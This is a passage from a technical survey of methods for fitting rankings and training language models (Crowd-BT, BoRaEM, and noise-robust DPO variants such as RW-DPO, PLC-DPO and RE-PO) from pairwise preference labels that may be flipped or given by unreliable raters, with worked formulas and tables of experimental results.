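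| Average rater quality | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, everyone starts as perfect | Crowd-BT, start from five gold items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.918 | 0.917 |
| 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 0.500 | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| 0.333 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |
| 0.166 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.878 |

In the bottom two rows, the accuracies of the two versions of Crowd-BT add up to about 1. The failed runs therefore produced almost exactly the same ranking as the successful runs, but reversed. At an average quality of 0.5, plain Bradley-Terry ordered just over half of the pairs correctly, and this slight advantage was enough for Crowd-BT to find the right direction.

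An asymmetric prior can also determine the direction. Chen and colleagues describe a Bayesian version with a prior under which the average rater is right about 91% of the time. Shejole and colleagues instead use a normal prior for b centred on zero. This prior gives b and −b equal density, so the direction depends on their starting value of 0.8 for every rater.

Two of Shejole and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with this. In one set of simulations, they drew reliabilities uniformly between −1 and 1. Good and inverted raters then nearly cancel out, so an algorithm that starts every rater at 0.8 should reverse the ranking in about half of the runs. Yet they report consistently high accuracy. They also report that starting at −0.8 works as well as starting at 0.8, although the symmetry implies that it would reverse the estimated ranking. Both results would make sense if they had corrected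 reversed rankings during evaluation, which a developer could do only with outside knowledge.

Gold items supply that knowledge. To settle the direction, a developer can compare the final ranking with a few known answers and reverse it if most of them disagree, without testing every rater. If the ranking is 88% accurate in the right direction, five independent gold items would identify the direction about 99% of the time. Testing individual raters takes more control questions. *IMDB-WIKI-SbS* (Pavlichenko and Ustalov, 2021) mixed one with every three regular questions when collecting face comparisons, so a quarter of the workers' judgments went on quality control.

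Chen and colleagues suggest treating a pair as gold if more than ten raters have judged it and at least 90% agree. This avoids paying experts but again assumes that the majority is right, so it would fail exactly when a developer needs gold items to find the direction.

### How BoRaEM fits the model

Shejole and colleagues fit the Boltzmann-rational model with an algorithm called BoRaEM, published in August 2026. Its main device is to give each label a hidden positive number ω, drawn from a Pólya-Gamma distribution. Write m = b_s(r_w − r_l) for the margin as rater s perceives it. Once ω is known, the log-likelihood of a label is, apart from constants,

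m/2 − ωm²/2

This is quadratic, unlike log σ(m), so the updates have simple formulas. Since ω is unknown, the expectation step replaces it with its average at the current margin:

κ = tanh(m/2) / (2m), or 1/4 if m = 0

The maximisation step alternates between the reliabilities and the scores. With the scores fixed, the new reliability of rater s is

b_s = Σ d_i / (2 Σ κ_i d_i²)

where the sums run over that rater's labels, and d_i is the chosen item's score minus the rejected item's score. A rater who usually picks the higher-scored item gets a positive b, and one who usually picks the lower-scored item gets a negative b. If a rater judges ten pairs with a score gap of 1 and agrees with the scores on seven, b converges to 0.85. With five agreements it is 0, and with three it is −0.85.

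These formulas give extreme results for raters with few labels. If all ten choices agreed with the scores, b would grow without limit. This corresponds to a variance shrinking to zero, except that the likelihood here stays bounded. BoRaEM's prior keeps b finite by adding a constant to the denominator. With the default setting, a rater with seven agreements out of ten gets a b of 0.58 instead of 0.85, while one with 70 out of 100 gets 0.81.

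With the reliabilities fixed, the scores minimise

Σ κ_i b_s² (r_w − r_l − 1/(2κ_i b_s))²

This supplies a numerical residual, which a choice alone lacks. Each label acts like a report that the chosen item leads by 1/(2κ_i b_s) points, weighted in proportion to b_s², the inverse of the inflation factor. If b_s is negative, the lead is negative too, so the label counts in favour of the rejected item.

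*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) had already derived closed-form EM updates for a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model with rater quality. Shejole and colleagues add a theoretical analysis based on matrix sensing, the problem of recovering a matrix from linear measurements. Multiplying every rater's reliability by every item's score gives a matrix with one row per rater and one column per item. Its rows are multiples of one another, so it has rank one. Each comparison measures the difference between two entries in a row. Results from matrix sensing rule out bad local minima if the measurements roughly preserve the size of every relevant matrix, a condition called the restricted isometry property.

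The theorem's assumptions are very restrictive. It sets the limit on scores at 0.1 in either direction, so even a perfect rater would choose the better of two items at most 55% of the time. It requires the number of comparisons to be at least a constant times

MK/δ²

where M is the number of raters, K the number of items and δ an error tolerance. For the face data, MK alone is about 37 million, roughly 150 times the number of comparisons available. The proof also assumes that no rater's comparisons form a cycle, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. Unless raters repeat comparisons, this limits each of them to K − 1, and the total to less than MK. But the constant in the proof is about 10 and δ must be below 0.005, so the first requirement comes to hundreds of thousands of times MK. Without repeats, no dataset can meet both conditions.

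Even under these assumptions, the guarantee covers only the individual maximisation steps. If a rank-one matrix fits a step's target well, every local minimum of that step's objective is close to the global minimum. The whole algorithm converges to a point where the likelihood is flat, but that point may not maximise the likelihood or be close to the true scores, so the support for BoRaEM comes from its experimental results.

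### Faces, reading passages and injected spammers

For the face dataset, Pavlichenko and Ustalov asked workers on the Toloka crowdsourcing platform which of two people looked older. They collected 250,249 comparisons of 9,150 photographs from 4,091 workers, an average of 61 per worker, and only one worker judged each pair. Shejole and colleagues tested ranking methods on these data and on a subset of Chen and colleagues' dataset with 624 workers and 11,763 comparisons of reading passages. They compared each method's ranking with the recorded ages or reading levels using Kendall's tau, the share of item pairs in the correct order minus the share in the wrong order.

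| Method | Faces | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.5754 | 0.3407 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.5787 | 0.3779 |
| Boltzmann-rational model, gradient descent | 0.5793 | 0.3688 |
| BoRaEM | 0.5795 | 0.3698 |

BoRaEM did best on the faces, but only slightly, with an accuracy of 79.21% compared with 79.01% for plain Bradley-Terry. One likely reason for the small gain is that Pavlichenko and Ustalov had already removed many bad workers. They admitted only the top half of the platform's workers and blocked anyone who failed gold comparisons, which showed people more than 20 years apart in age. Such easy questions catch workers who click at random but not those who are mediocre at judging age.

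Errors in the reference data make such small differences harder to interpret. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that many of the recorded ages and genders are wrong, and reconstructs ages from dates of birth and the year of each picture. Pavlichenko and Ustalov mention only wrong gender labels and believe there are too few to affect the evaluation. BoRaEM's speed advantage is clearer. It took 6.6 seconds on the faces, compared with 83 seconds for gradient descent on the same model and 138 seconds for Crowd-BT.

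Modelling reliability helped more on the reading passages, where Crowd-BT raised tau by 0.037, about nine times BoRaEM's gain on the faces. Crowd-BT may suit this task better because it allows for occasional mistakes on clear comparisons, but one dataset isn't enough to establish that.

To test robustness, Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to the face data, up to 80% of the original number of workers, or 44.4% of the enlarged total. The spammers chose at random in one test, always picked the same side in another and inverted their answers in a third. A fourth test mixed the three types equally. Each spammer supplied about as many comparisons as a real worker. BoRaEM and the other models with a reliability multiplier were the most robust, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT, a model that allows for position bias, while plain Bradley-Terry deteriorated substantially.

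The inverted spammers show most clearly why. If 44.4% of otherwise honest labels are inverted, the factor 1 − 2ε reduces the preference visible in the pooled data to about a ninth of its original strength. A model that has identified the inverted raters loses no information, because a rater with b = −1 is as informative as one with b = 1. But spammers never quite reached a majority in the tests. If they did, starting every rater at 0.8 could lead to the reversed solution. The spammers also followed fixed rules and didn't adapt or collude.

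Estimating rater reliability can reduce accuracy when there are few labels per rater and no inverted raters to correct. In simulations with 500 raters, 100 items and reliabilities between 0 and 1, plain Bradley-Terry was more accurate than BoRaEM and Crowd-BT at the smallest sample sizes, which began at four comparisons per rater. With so few labels, an honest rater can look inverted by chance. One who is right 80% of the time has about a 10% chance of getting at least two of their first three answers wrong.

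A developer who is still collecting labels can choose who gets the next comparison. Chen and colleagues choose the rater and pair together, based on how much they expect to learn about both the scores and the rater. When they ignored what they could learn about the rater, accuracy rose quickly and then fell, because bad raters kept receiving work. With a setting that balanced the two, they report reaching 90% of the best accuracy on the reading data at 3% of the labelling cost.

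### Flagging raters who favour one side

A rater who always clicks the left-hand item gets a reliability near zero in the Boltzmann-rational model, provided that the order is random. The model treats the bias as noise. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, treat it as a mean shift instead. With item i on the left and item j on the right, rater a's answer is

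y = r_i − r_j + g_a + e

where y is positive if the rater prefers the left-hand item, g_a is the rater's position bias and e is noise. They assume that g_a is zero for most raters and estimate it with the convex penalty λ Σ |g_a|, so this is the mean-shift model with one shift per rater.

The number of flags depends on λ, and nobody knows in advance how many raters are biased. Xu and colleagues therefore choose the cut-off to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of unbiased raters among those flagged. They adapt the knockoff filter, which gives each rater a decoy variable in the regression. The decoy has the same pattern of correlations as the rater's own variable but no effect on the answers.

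The filter lowers λ gradually and records whether the rater or the decoy gets a non-zero shift first. For a sound rater, either is equally likely. The number of decoys that come first therefore estimates how many sound raters have come first by chance. The filter uses the loosest cut-off at which

(1 + decoys that came first) / (raters who came first) ≤ q

and flags the raters in the denominator. With q = 10%, it could flag 40 raters if at most three decoys had also passed the cut-off.

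Xu and colleagues prove that this keeps the false discovery rate at or below q if there are at least as many comparisons as items plus twice the number of raters. A less strict version drops the 1 from the numerator, but its guarantee applies to a smaller ratio, with 1/q added to the number of flags in the denominator. The model also assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every comparison. Left-or-right answers can't satisfy this exactly, because their noise depends on the score gap.

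In simulations with 100 sound and 50 biased raters and a target false discovery rate of q = 10%, the filter found 48 to 50 of the biased raters on average. The actual false discovery rate was about 10% to 13%. On real data, the filter flagged 17 of 94 raters who had compared ages in photographs and 6 of 346 who had compared reading levels. Nobody knew which of these raters were biased, so Xu and colleagues could only check whether the flags looked reasonable.

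The six flags must have come from the less strict version, since 1/6 exceeds 10%. That version's guarantee is weak with so few flags, because it would allow an average of about 1.6 of the six, or 27%, to be wrong.

Counting left and right clicks would be simpler but less accurate. Two raters in the reading data each clicked left in all six of their comparisons. One agreed with the overall ranking on five and the other on three, and the filter flagged only the second. In a dataset on image quality, every flagged rater who clicked only one side clicked left. Xu and colleagues found that the platform selected the left-hand button by default and that some raters had accepted that default.

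Xu and colleagues keep the labels of raters flagged as biased and refit the scores with a shift for each of those raters. On the photographs, this reordered several closely ranked faces to better match their true ages. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) introduced FactorBT, which includes such biases in its model of each vote. As Shejole and colleagues describe it, each rater judges by the items' scores with some probability and otherwise responds to irrelevant features, such as position on the screen.

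Position bias is easier to identify than inversion because left and right are known in advance, so there is no mirror-image solution. But a filter for position bias can miss inverted raters, because if the responses are shown in random order, these raters choose each side about equally often and their estimated shift is close to zero.

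## Can wrong labels be found when each comparison has only one?

If a dataset has one label for each comparison and no record of who supplied it, the only evidence against a label is its conflict with the model's ranking of the two responses. Let m be the model's margin in favour of the recorded choice, which is negative when the model ranks the rejected response higher. Ordinary training increases m with a gradient of size 1 − σ(m). Methods for noisy labels change this gradient in different ways, and only some of them also identify suspect labels.

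### One flip rate for the whole dataset

The simplest correction assumes that a known share ε of the labels is flipped at random. Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023, with the loss

−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed robust DPO (rDPO) in 2024, with the loss

[−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

cDPO gives every label a fixed share of the opposite label's loss, which is known as label smoothing. rDPO subtracts that share and rescales the result. Averaged over random flips, its loss equals the ordinary loss on clean labels, so it restores the strength that the flips removed.

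Neither cDPO nor rDPO can locate a wrong label, because each method changes every label's pull on the model by the same amount. Differentiating the losses shows that cDPO subtracts ε from this pull and rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.2, the changes are −0.2 and +0.33, whether the model agrees with the label or strongly contradicts it.

A single flip rate can still identify suspects if it enters the likelihood directly, as in a model that Copas proposed in 1988:

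P(label) = (1 − ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m)

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a label is flipped is ε σ(−m) divided by this sum. With ε = 0.2 and m = −3, it is 83%. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu note in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) that cDPO's loss is an upper bound on the negative logarithm of this likelihood. The bound averages two logarithms with fixed weights, so cDPO treats every label as equally likely to be flipped, whatever the value of m.

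### A shift for every label

The method of Bukharin and colleagues, called R3M, adds a shift d to the margin of each label and minimises

−log σ(m + d) + λ|d|

A negative shift would increase both terms, so d is never below zero. For positive d the slope is λ − (1 − σ(m + d)), which is zero when σ(m + d) = 1 − λ. Solving for d gives

d = max(0, log((1 − λ)/λ) − m)

Bukharin and colleagues use this update, which plays the same role as soft thresholding does for numerical ratings. With λ = 0.2 the threshold is 1.39, so every label with a smaller margin gets a shift, including correct labels on close comparisons. For example, a label with m = 0.5, which has a probability of 62% under the model, gets a shift of 0.89.

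A developer would have to raise λ to σ(1), or about 0.73, to limit shifts to labels that the model contradicts by a margin of more than 1. At the start of DPO training, the model is usually a copy of the reference model, so every margin is zero and any λ below 0.5 gives every label a shift.

When the shift is substituted back into the loss, each label's pull equals the smaller of 1 − σ(m) and λ. R3M therefore caps the influence of each label, as the Huber loss does. This can limit the damage from wrong labels even when the shifts identify those labels poorly.

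Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the estimated scores for a finite set of prompts and responses, assuming the scores and true shifts are bounded. If s of n labels are corrupted and there are K prompt-response pairs, the squared error is at most a constant times (s + K)/n. This bound approaches zero as the dataset grows only if s grows more slowly than n. If 10% of the labels are wrong regardless of the dataset's size, the bound levels off above zero.

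Their theorem doesn't support their further claim that the method can identify outliers. It sets the penalty to 1/n on a loss averaged over n labels, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula for d. The threshold is then minus infinity and every shift is zero, so the theorem describes an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. The theorem also bounds the average squared error of the shifts, but estimating every shift as zero already makes this error small when few labels have a true shift and all shifts are bounded.

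The experiments use smaller penalties. In one set, Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots on three tasks with artificial labels and compared R3M with the standard loss. They tried three kinds of error, which were random errors that were more common on close comparisons, errors from a shortsighted rater, and flips of the comparisons with the largest true differences. The table shows the results for the last kind. Each cell gives performance with the standard loss and then with R3M, where 1 is the performance reached by training on the true reward.

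| Task | 6.25% flipped | 12.5% flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.09 / 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.21 / 0.26 |
| Hopper | 0.19 / 0.29 | 0.15 / 0.19 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

R3M had the higher average in every cell except the first, although results varied a lot between training runs. Both methods largely failed when a quarter of the labels were flipped on the clearest comparisons.

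In their language experiments, Bukharin and colleagues combined R3M with DPO on Llama-2 7B and used Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. R3M beat the model from before preference training in 64.1% of dialogue comparisons and 62.1% of summary comparisons, while plain DPO beat it in 59.9% and 57.7%. With 800 test prompts per task, each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. Training once, removing low-margin labels and training again did slightly better than R3M on summaries but took twice the compute.

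R3M gave a shift to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarisation labels. The judge agreed with these labels less often than with the others, which Bukharin and colleagues take as evidence that the shifts identify outliers. The judge would also agree less often with correct labels on close comparisons, so the lower agreement doesn't establish how many of the shifted labels were wrong.

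### Ignoring strong contradictions

Capping the pull still leaves a wrong label with some influence, however strongly the model contradicts it. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, prove that DPO, cDPO and rDPO all have this weakness, so none of them is redescending. Their alternative, Hölder-DPO, replaces the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure of mismatch between model and data that DPO implicitly minimises, with a more robust one called the Hölder divergence. Apart from constants and terms that don't depend on the label, the pull becomes

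σ(m)^γ (1 − σ(m))

where γ is a positive setting. The first factor approaches zero as the contradiction grows. The table compares the pulls with ε = 0.2, λ = 0.2 and γ = 1.

| Method | m = −3 | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| cDPO | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.15 |
| rDPO | 1.29 | 1.06 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| R3M | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
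| Copas's likelihood | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Copas's likelihood is redescending too. The drawback is that a correct label also loses its influence when the model is confidently wrong, so it can no longer correct the model.

After training, Hölder-DPO ranks labels by the probability the model gives them and treats the least probable as the most likely to be wrong. It can also estimate the flip rate ε without a clean validation set, provided that σ(m)^γ averages close to zero over flipped labels once the model is accurate. The average over the whole dataset is then about 1 − ε times the average over clean labels.

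The requirement holds for flipped labels on clear-cut comparisons but not on close ones. In a simplified case with γ = 1, every comparison has the same true margin, the model's margin matches it, and 20% of the labels are flipped. At a true margin of 5, the shortfall gives an estimated flip rate of 19.7%. At a margin of 1, the estimate is only 7%, because a flipped label often looks plausible.

Fujisawa and colleagues applied Hölder-DPO to HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons published by Anthropic. They report substantial noise and say that removing the suspected mislabels improved the results of several training methods. They also cite earlier work that puts the share of inconsistent labels in this dataset above 25%. R3M shifted only 1.2% of labels from the same source. Neither figure directly measures the flip rate, because an inconsistent label isn't necessarily a flip and the number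 of shifts depends on λ.

### A weight for every label

Luo and colleagues published RW-DPO in October 2026. It gives each label its own weight w, which is the probability that the label reports the true preference instead of the opposite one. This is Crowd-BT with a separate reliability for each label instead of each rater. If a = tanh(m/2), which runs from −1 for complete contradiction to 1 for complete agreement, then

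P(label) = ½ + (w − ½)a

As in Crowd-BT, a label has its full effect at w = 1, none at w = ½ and the opposite effect at w = 0.

Without a penalty, the fit would reverse every label the model contradicted and so confirm whatever the model had already learned. RW-DPO therefore penalises u = −log w, as Gao and Fang did for numerical data. With w_sat as the weight below which a further reduction costs nothing, and U = −log w_sat, the penalty is

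- λ(u − u²/(2U)) if u ≤ U
- λU/2 if u > U

Near u = 0 it behaves like Gao and Fang's penalty, but it then flattens, so a full reversal has a finite cost.

To update a weight, the algorithm replaces the penalty with a straight line in log w that touches it at the current weight. The line's slope is s = λ(1 − u/U), or zero if u exceeds U. If the model agrees with the label, the new weight is 1. If it disagrees, the new weight is

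w = min(1, s(1 + |a|) / (2|a|(1 + s)))

Luo and colleagues alternate this step with ordinary training on the weighted labels. Margins tend to grow during training, so a fixed λ would flag more and more labels. To prevent this, they divide the margins by a robust estimate of their standard deviation before computing a. They also set λ = e^c − 1, so the first update lowers a label's weight only if the model contradicts the label by more than c of these standard deviations.

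Suppose c = 1 and w_sat = 0.3. A label that the model contradicts by half a standard deviation keeps its full weight. At 1.5 standard deviations, the weight falls to 0.81 on the first update and settles at 0.71 if the model stays fixed. At 2 standard deviations, the weight first falls to 0.73 and then keeps falling. Once it drops below 0.3, the next update sets it to zero, and the label is fully reversed.

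With w_sat = 0.005 and the same c, reversal is impossible and no weight falls below 0.61. A label with a weight of 0.5 has no influence. Near a margin of zero, the weight multiplies a label's pull by 2w − 1, so a label with a weight of 0.61 keeps only 22% of its pull.

Like Crowd-BT, RW-DPO has a mirror-image solution. It avoids that solution by starting from a DPO fit with all weights at 1 and penalising reversals, which again assumes that most labels are right.

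### Blending each label with its opposite

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, use a fixed formula instead of estimating a weight. They subtract a running average from each margin and divide the result by a running standard deviation to get z. Each label then receives three scores:

- clean: log π_clean + z/τ_dir
- flip: log π_flip − z/τ_dir
- tie: log π_tie − |z|/τ_tie

The π terms are starting weights, and the τ settings control how quickly the scores change with z. PLC-DPO converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 and uses them to mix three losses. The clean loss is ordinary DPO, the flip loss is DPO on the opposite label, and the tie loss pushes the margin towards zero. The method adds this mixture to ordinary DPO only after a warm-up period and gives it more weight when one share is clearly the largest.

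Subtracting the average can make correct labels look flipped, because a label can have a negative z without contradicting the model. With equal starting weights and the settings from the main experiments, a label one standard deviation below the average would have a 91% probability of being flipped, 6% of being a tie and 2% of being clean. If the margins were normally distributed, about 16% of labels would be at least that far below the average even if none were wrong. In one of Cho and colleagues' tests, 5% of the labels were flipped, but flip was the most probable state for 26% of the labels. They warn that these shares aren't a ground-truth audit of the dataset.

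### How much one label can reveal

Even a model that knew the true margins could not identify every flip, because honest raters sometimes choose the worse response. Luo and colleagues calculate the smallest possible error for deciding whether a single label is sound or reversed, if both are equally likely beforehand:

1 / (1 + exp|m|)

This is 12% at a true margin of 2 and 0.67% at a margin of 5.

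Flipped labels are usually less common than unflipped ones, so a label that contradicts the true margin is weaker evidence of a flip. The last column shows how many of these contradicting labels are flips if 10% of all labels are flipped.

| True margin | Smallest possible error, equal odds | Flips among contradicting labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 27% | 23% |
| 2 | 12% | 45% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 69% |
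| 5 | 0.67% | 94% |

In the row for a tie, either direction can serve as the contradiction, since the label carries no information. At a margin of 2, a contradicting label is still slightly more likely to be an honest choice than a flip. Flagging all such labels would therefore give a precision (the share of flags that are correct) below one half.

Finding every flip without a mistake is much harder than classifying one label. At large margins the error per label is about exp(−|m|), so the expected number of mistakes among n labels is about n exp(−|m|). This number falls below one only when the margins exceed log n. For 20,000 labels, log n is 9.9, a margin at which honest raters would choose the worse response about once in 20,000 comparisons. If every margin were 5, the best possible test would still make about 134 mistakes.

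Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO can find nearly all flipped labels in a linear model with a fixed number of features, even when they make up a constant share of all labels. The theorem requires true margins that grow faster than log n, a value of c that shrinks towards zero, and a first fit that points in the right direction. The first condition is unrealistic for a growing dataset, since collecting more labels doesn't make the comparisons clearer. None of the settings in their experiments meets the main theorem's conditions. An extension covers c = 1 with w_sat = 0.3 if the weight updates run to convergence.

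### Precision in simulated data

These methods are most likely to find flipped labels when the correct answer is clear-cut. Luo and colleagues simulated a linear model in which they flipped 5% or 10% of the labels, all on comparisons with a true margin of at least 3.5. The table shows the average results. Trimmed logistic regression, included for comparison, discards the labels that fit worst.

| Method | Flips flagged | Good labels flagged | Precision |
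|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed logistic regression | 94% | 0.4% | 0.95 |
| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 0.91 |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15.1% | 0.35 |
| Mean shift with absolute-value penalty | 99% | 34.5% | 0.19 |

Correct labels far outnumber flipped ones, so even a moderate rate of false flags greatly lowers precision. The mean-shift method, which uses the same kind of penalty as R3M, found almost every flip but produced about four false flags for each correct one. Luo and colleagues tuned every method for prediction, so a larger λ might have improved the mean-shift method's precision. They also tuned on clean labels for a fifth of the comparisons, which a developer wouldn't normally have.

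RW-DPO detected flipped labels more accurately when the flips were clearer. If any weight below 1 counts as a flag, it found 70% of flips with a precision of 0.83 when they could occur at margins as low as 1.5. When flips occurred only at margins of 4.5 or more, it found 98% with a precision of 0.94. With c = 1 and w_sat = 0.3, full reversals had a precision of 0.98 to 0.99 but covered only 27% of flips in the first case and 85% in the second.

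A method can estimate coefficients accurately without accurately identifying which labels are wrong. In another simulation, Luo and colleagues flipped 10% to 40% of the labels at random and measured the distance between the estimated and true coefficients, relative to the size of the true ones. The average error was 0.632 for DPO, 0.381 for RW-DPO and 0.385 for Copas's likelihood, which uses a single flip rate for all labels. The random flips had mostly shrunk the coefficients without changing their direction, so a global correction could remove most of the error they caused.

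### Flags and win rates on a language model

The flags were much less accurate on a language model. Luo and colleagues took 19,852 labels from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated ratings, and flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of them at random. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for two epochs, or passes through the data. They set c to 0.85 and w_sat to 0.005, which lowers the weights of suspect labels but never reverses them.

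| Labels flipped | Flips flagged | Other labels flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 11% | 0.24 |
| 20% | 31% | 11% | 0.40 |
| 30% | 30% | 13% | 0.50 |

Flagging labels at random would give a precision of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, so RW-DPO's flags are better than chance, but they would be of little use for cleaning the data. With 10% of labels flipped, RW-DPO flagged about 610 flipped labels and 1,930 that had not been flipped. Deleting every flagged label would reduce the flip rate only from 10% to 7.9%.

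The model's limited accuracy largely explains this. After training on data with 10% of the labels flipped, its predictions matched only 64% of the clean labels on held-out comparisons. If its accuracy were similar on the training data, flagging every label that contradicts its prediction would give a precision of about 0.17. RW-DPO does somewhat better by flagging only the stronger contradictions.

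The precision figures may also be too low, since UltraFeedback probably contains errors of its own. Cho and colleagues found that a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels in 8,000 unaltered comparisons. Some of the labels that RW-DPO appeared to flag falsely could therefore have been wrong from the start.

Training improved even though the flags were weak. The table gives each method's percentage win rate against DPO trained on the unaltered labels for the same two epochs. A reward model judged the responses. Luo and colleagues gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate.

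| Method | No flips added | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Correcting the added flips can't explain all of the advantage, because RW-DPO and PLC-DPO also beat DPO when no flips were added. They may have corrected errors already in the data, or their losses may help for another reason. The stable win rates also depended on training time. After one epoch, RW-DPO's win rate against the same reference fell from 46.2% with 10% flips to 31.6% with 30%, and PLC-DPO's fell from 44.8% to 32.6%.

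The two methods whose responses had the best win rates, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, were the worst at predicting preferences. After two epochs of training with 30% of labels flipped, they agreed with 61.2% and 61.0% of clean held-out labels, compared with 66.9% for cDPO and 65.3% for DPO.

Luo and colleagues also measured whether the corrections were concentrated on flipped labels. With RW-DPO, flipped labels received 26% to 51% of the total reduction in weight, and their average reduction was 2.4 to 3.2 times that of other labels. PLC-DPO put almost exactly the same weight on the opposite label whether or not a label had been flipped. Yet the two methods had nearly identical average win rates, 54.1% and 54.0%. A better-trained model is therefore not evidence that a method has located the errors.

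The result for PLC-DPO is less certain because Luo and colleagues reconstructed its corrections from the final model. By then, training may have fitted some of the flips and hidden the contradictions. Cho and colleagues tracked the flip shares during training and measured how often a randomly chosen flipped label had a higher share than a randomly chosen unflipped one. With 20% of labels flipped, the figure was 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. In tests of what they call hard-pair corruption, it was only 29% with 5% of labels flipped, so PLC-DPO tended to treat flipped labels as more reliable than unflipped ones. With 30% flipped, the figure rose to 59%.

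Cho and colleagues' comparisons show that putting weight on the opposite label improves training, but the reason is unclear from them. They trained a model on UltraFeedback without adding flipped labels and tested it on four benchmarks, using a reward model as the judge. PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO was 59.0%, and it fell to 51.6% without the flip loss and to 57.6% without the tie loss. In a separate check on a larger model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, PLC-DPO's win rates against DPO were 56.8% and 61.3% on two benchmarks.

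### Using more than the margin

Other information about a comparison can indicate how likely its label is to be flipped, before the margin is considered. Xu, Ye, Chen and Zhang introduced a method that uses such information, FA-DPO, in 2026. According to Luo and colleagues, it estimates each label's flip probability by logistic regression on covariates, which are recorded features of the comparison.

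Suppose raters flip 30% of the labels they give within five seconds and 5% of the rest. A label that contradicts a true margin of 2 then has a 76% chance of being a flip if it was given fast and a 28% chance if it was given slowly. A developer could flag the fast label and keep the slow one, even though the margin is the same.

According to Luo and colleagues, FA-DPO is consistent only if its model of the flip probability is correct. Covariates that also affect the true preference are especially difficult. If raters usually choose the longer response, one can't tell from the labels alone whether they mistake length for quality or whether the longer responses are better. The rater's identity can also be a covariate. If it is the only one, each rater has the same flip probability for all their labels, which is the Crowd-BT model.

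## Does estimating rater reliability improve the trained model?

Crowd-BT scores each item separately, which suits language-model data poorly because few responses appear in several comparisons. A developer can instead use scores from the neural network being trained, which computes them from the text and can apply what it learned on one prompt to another. For example, if raters on many prompts prefer code that runs to code that doesn't, the network learns to score working code higher. If a rater then picks a broken program over a working one on a new prompt, that choice conflicts with the network's scores, even if nobody else has judged that prompt.

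### One training step of RE-PO

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) uses this idea to train language models with DPO and similar methods. It replaces the difference between item scores in the Crowd-BT likelihood with the DPO margin, and fits the result with EM. Let p be the probability the model currently gives to the reported choice, and η the reliability of the rater who reported it. Each training step has three parts.

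The first is to compute the posterior probability that the label is correct:

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Suppose η = 0.8 and p = 0.3, so the rater is fairly reliable but the model's prediction mildly favors the opposite label. The numerator is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the other term in the denominator is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The posterior is 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. The label is still more likely right than wrong because the rater's reliability outweighs the model's prediction.

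The second part updates the policy, which here means the language model, by minimising a weighted loss:

−w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p)

The label's pull on the margin is then w − p, which is 0.33 in the example, compared with 0.70 under plain DPO. The table shows how much the same label would count if it came from other raters.

| Rater's reliability | Probability that the label is correct | Pull towards the reported choice |
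|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.20 |

The third part updates the rater's reliability. In standard EM, the new value is the average of w over all the rater's labels. Recomputing that average after every policy update would be slow, so RE-PO uses only the current batch and moves part of the way:

η ← (1 − α)η + α × (average w of the rater's labels in the batch)

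With α = 0.1, and no other labels from this rater in the batch, the reliability falls from 0.8 to 0.783.

These updates distinguish between raters only after the model has begun to learn. DPO margins start at zero, so p is initially 0.5 and w equals η. At that point, the loss is ordinary label smoothing and the reliability estimates don't change. RE-PO starts all raters at the same reliability (0.9 in the main experiments), so the model first learns the preferences that most labels support, and the updates then estimate each rater's reliability from how well their labels agree with those preferences.

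On the first pass through the data, RE-PO computes w for each label before the model has trained on it. On later passes, the model may already have fitted the label, which makes the rater look more reliable.

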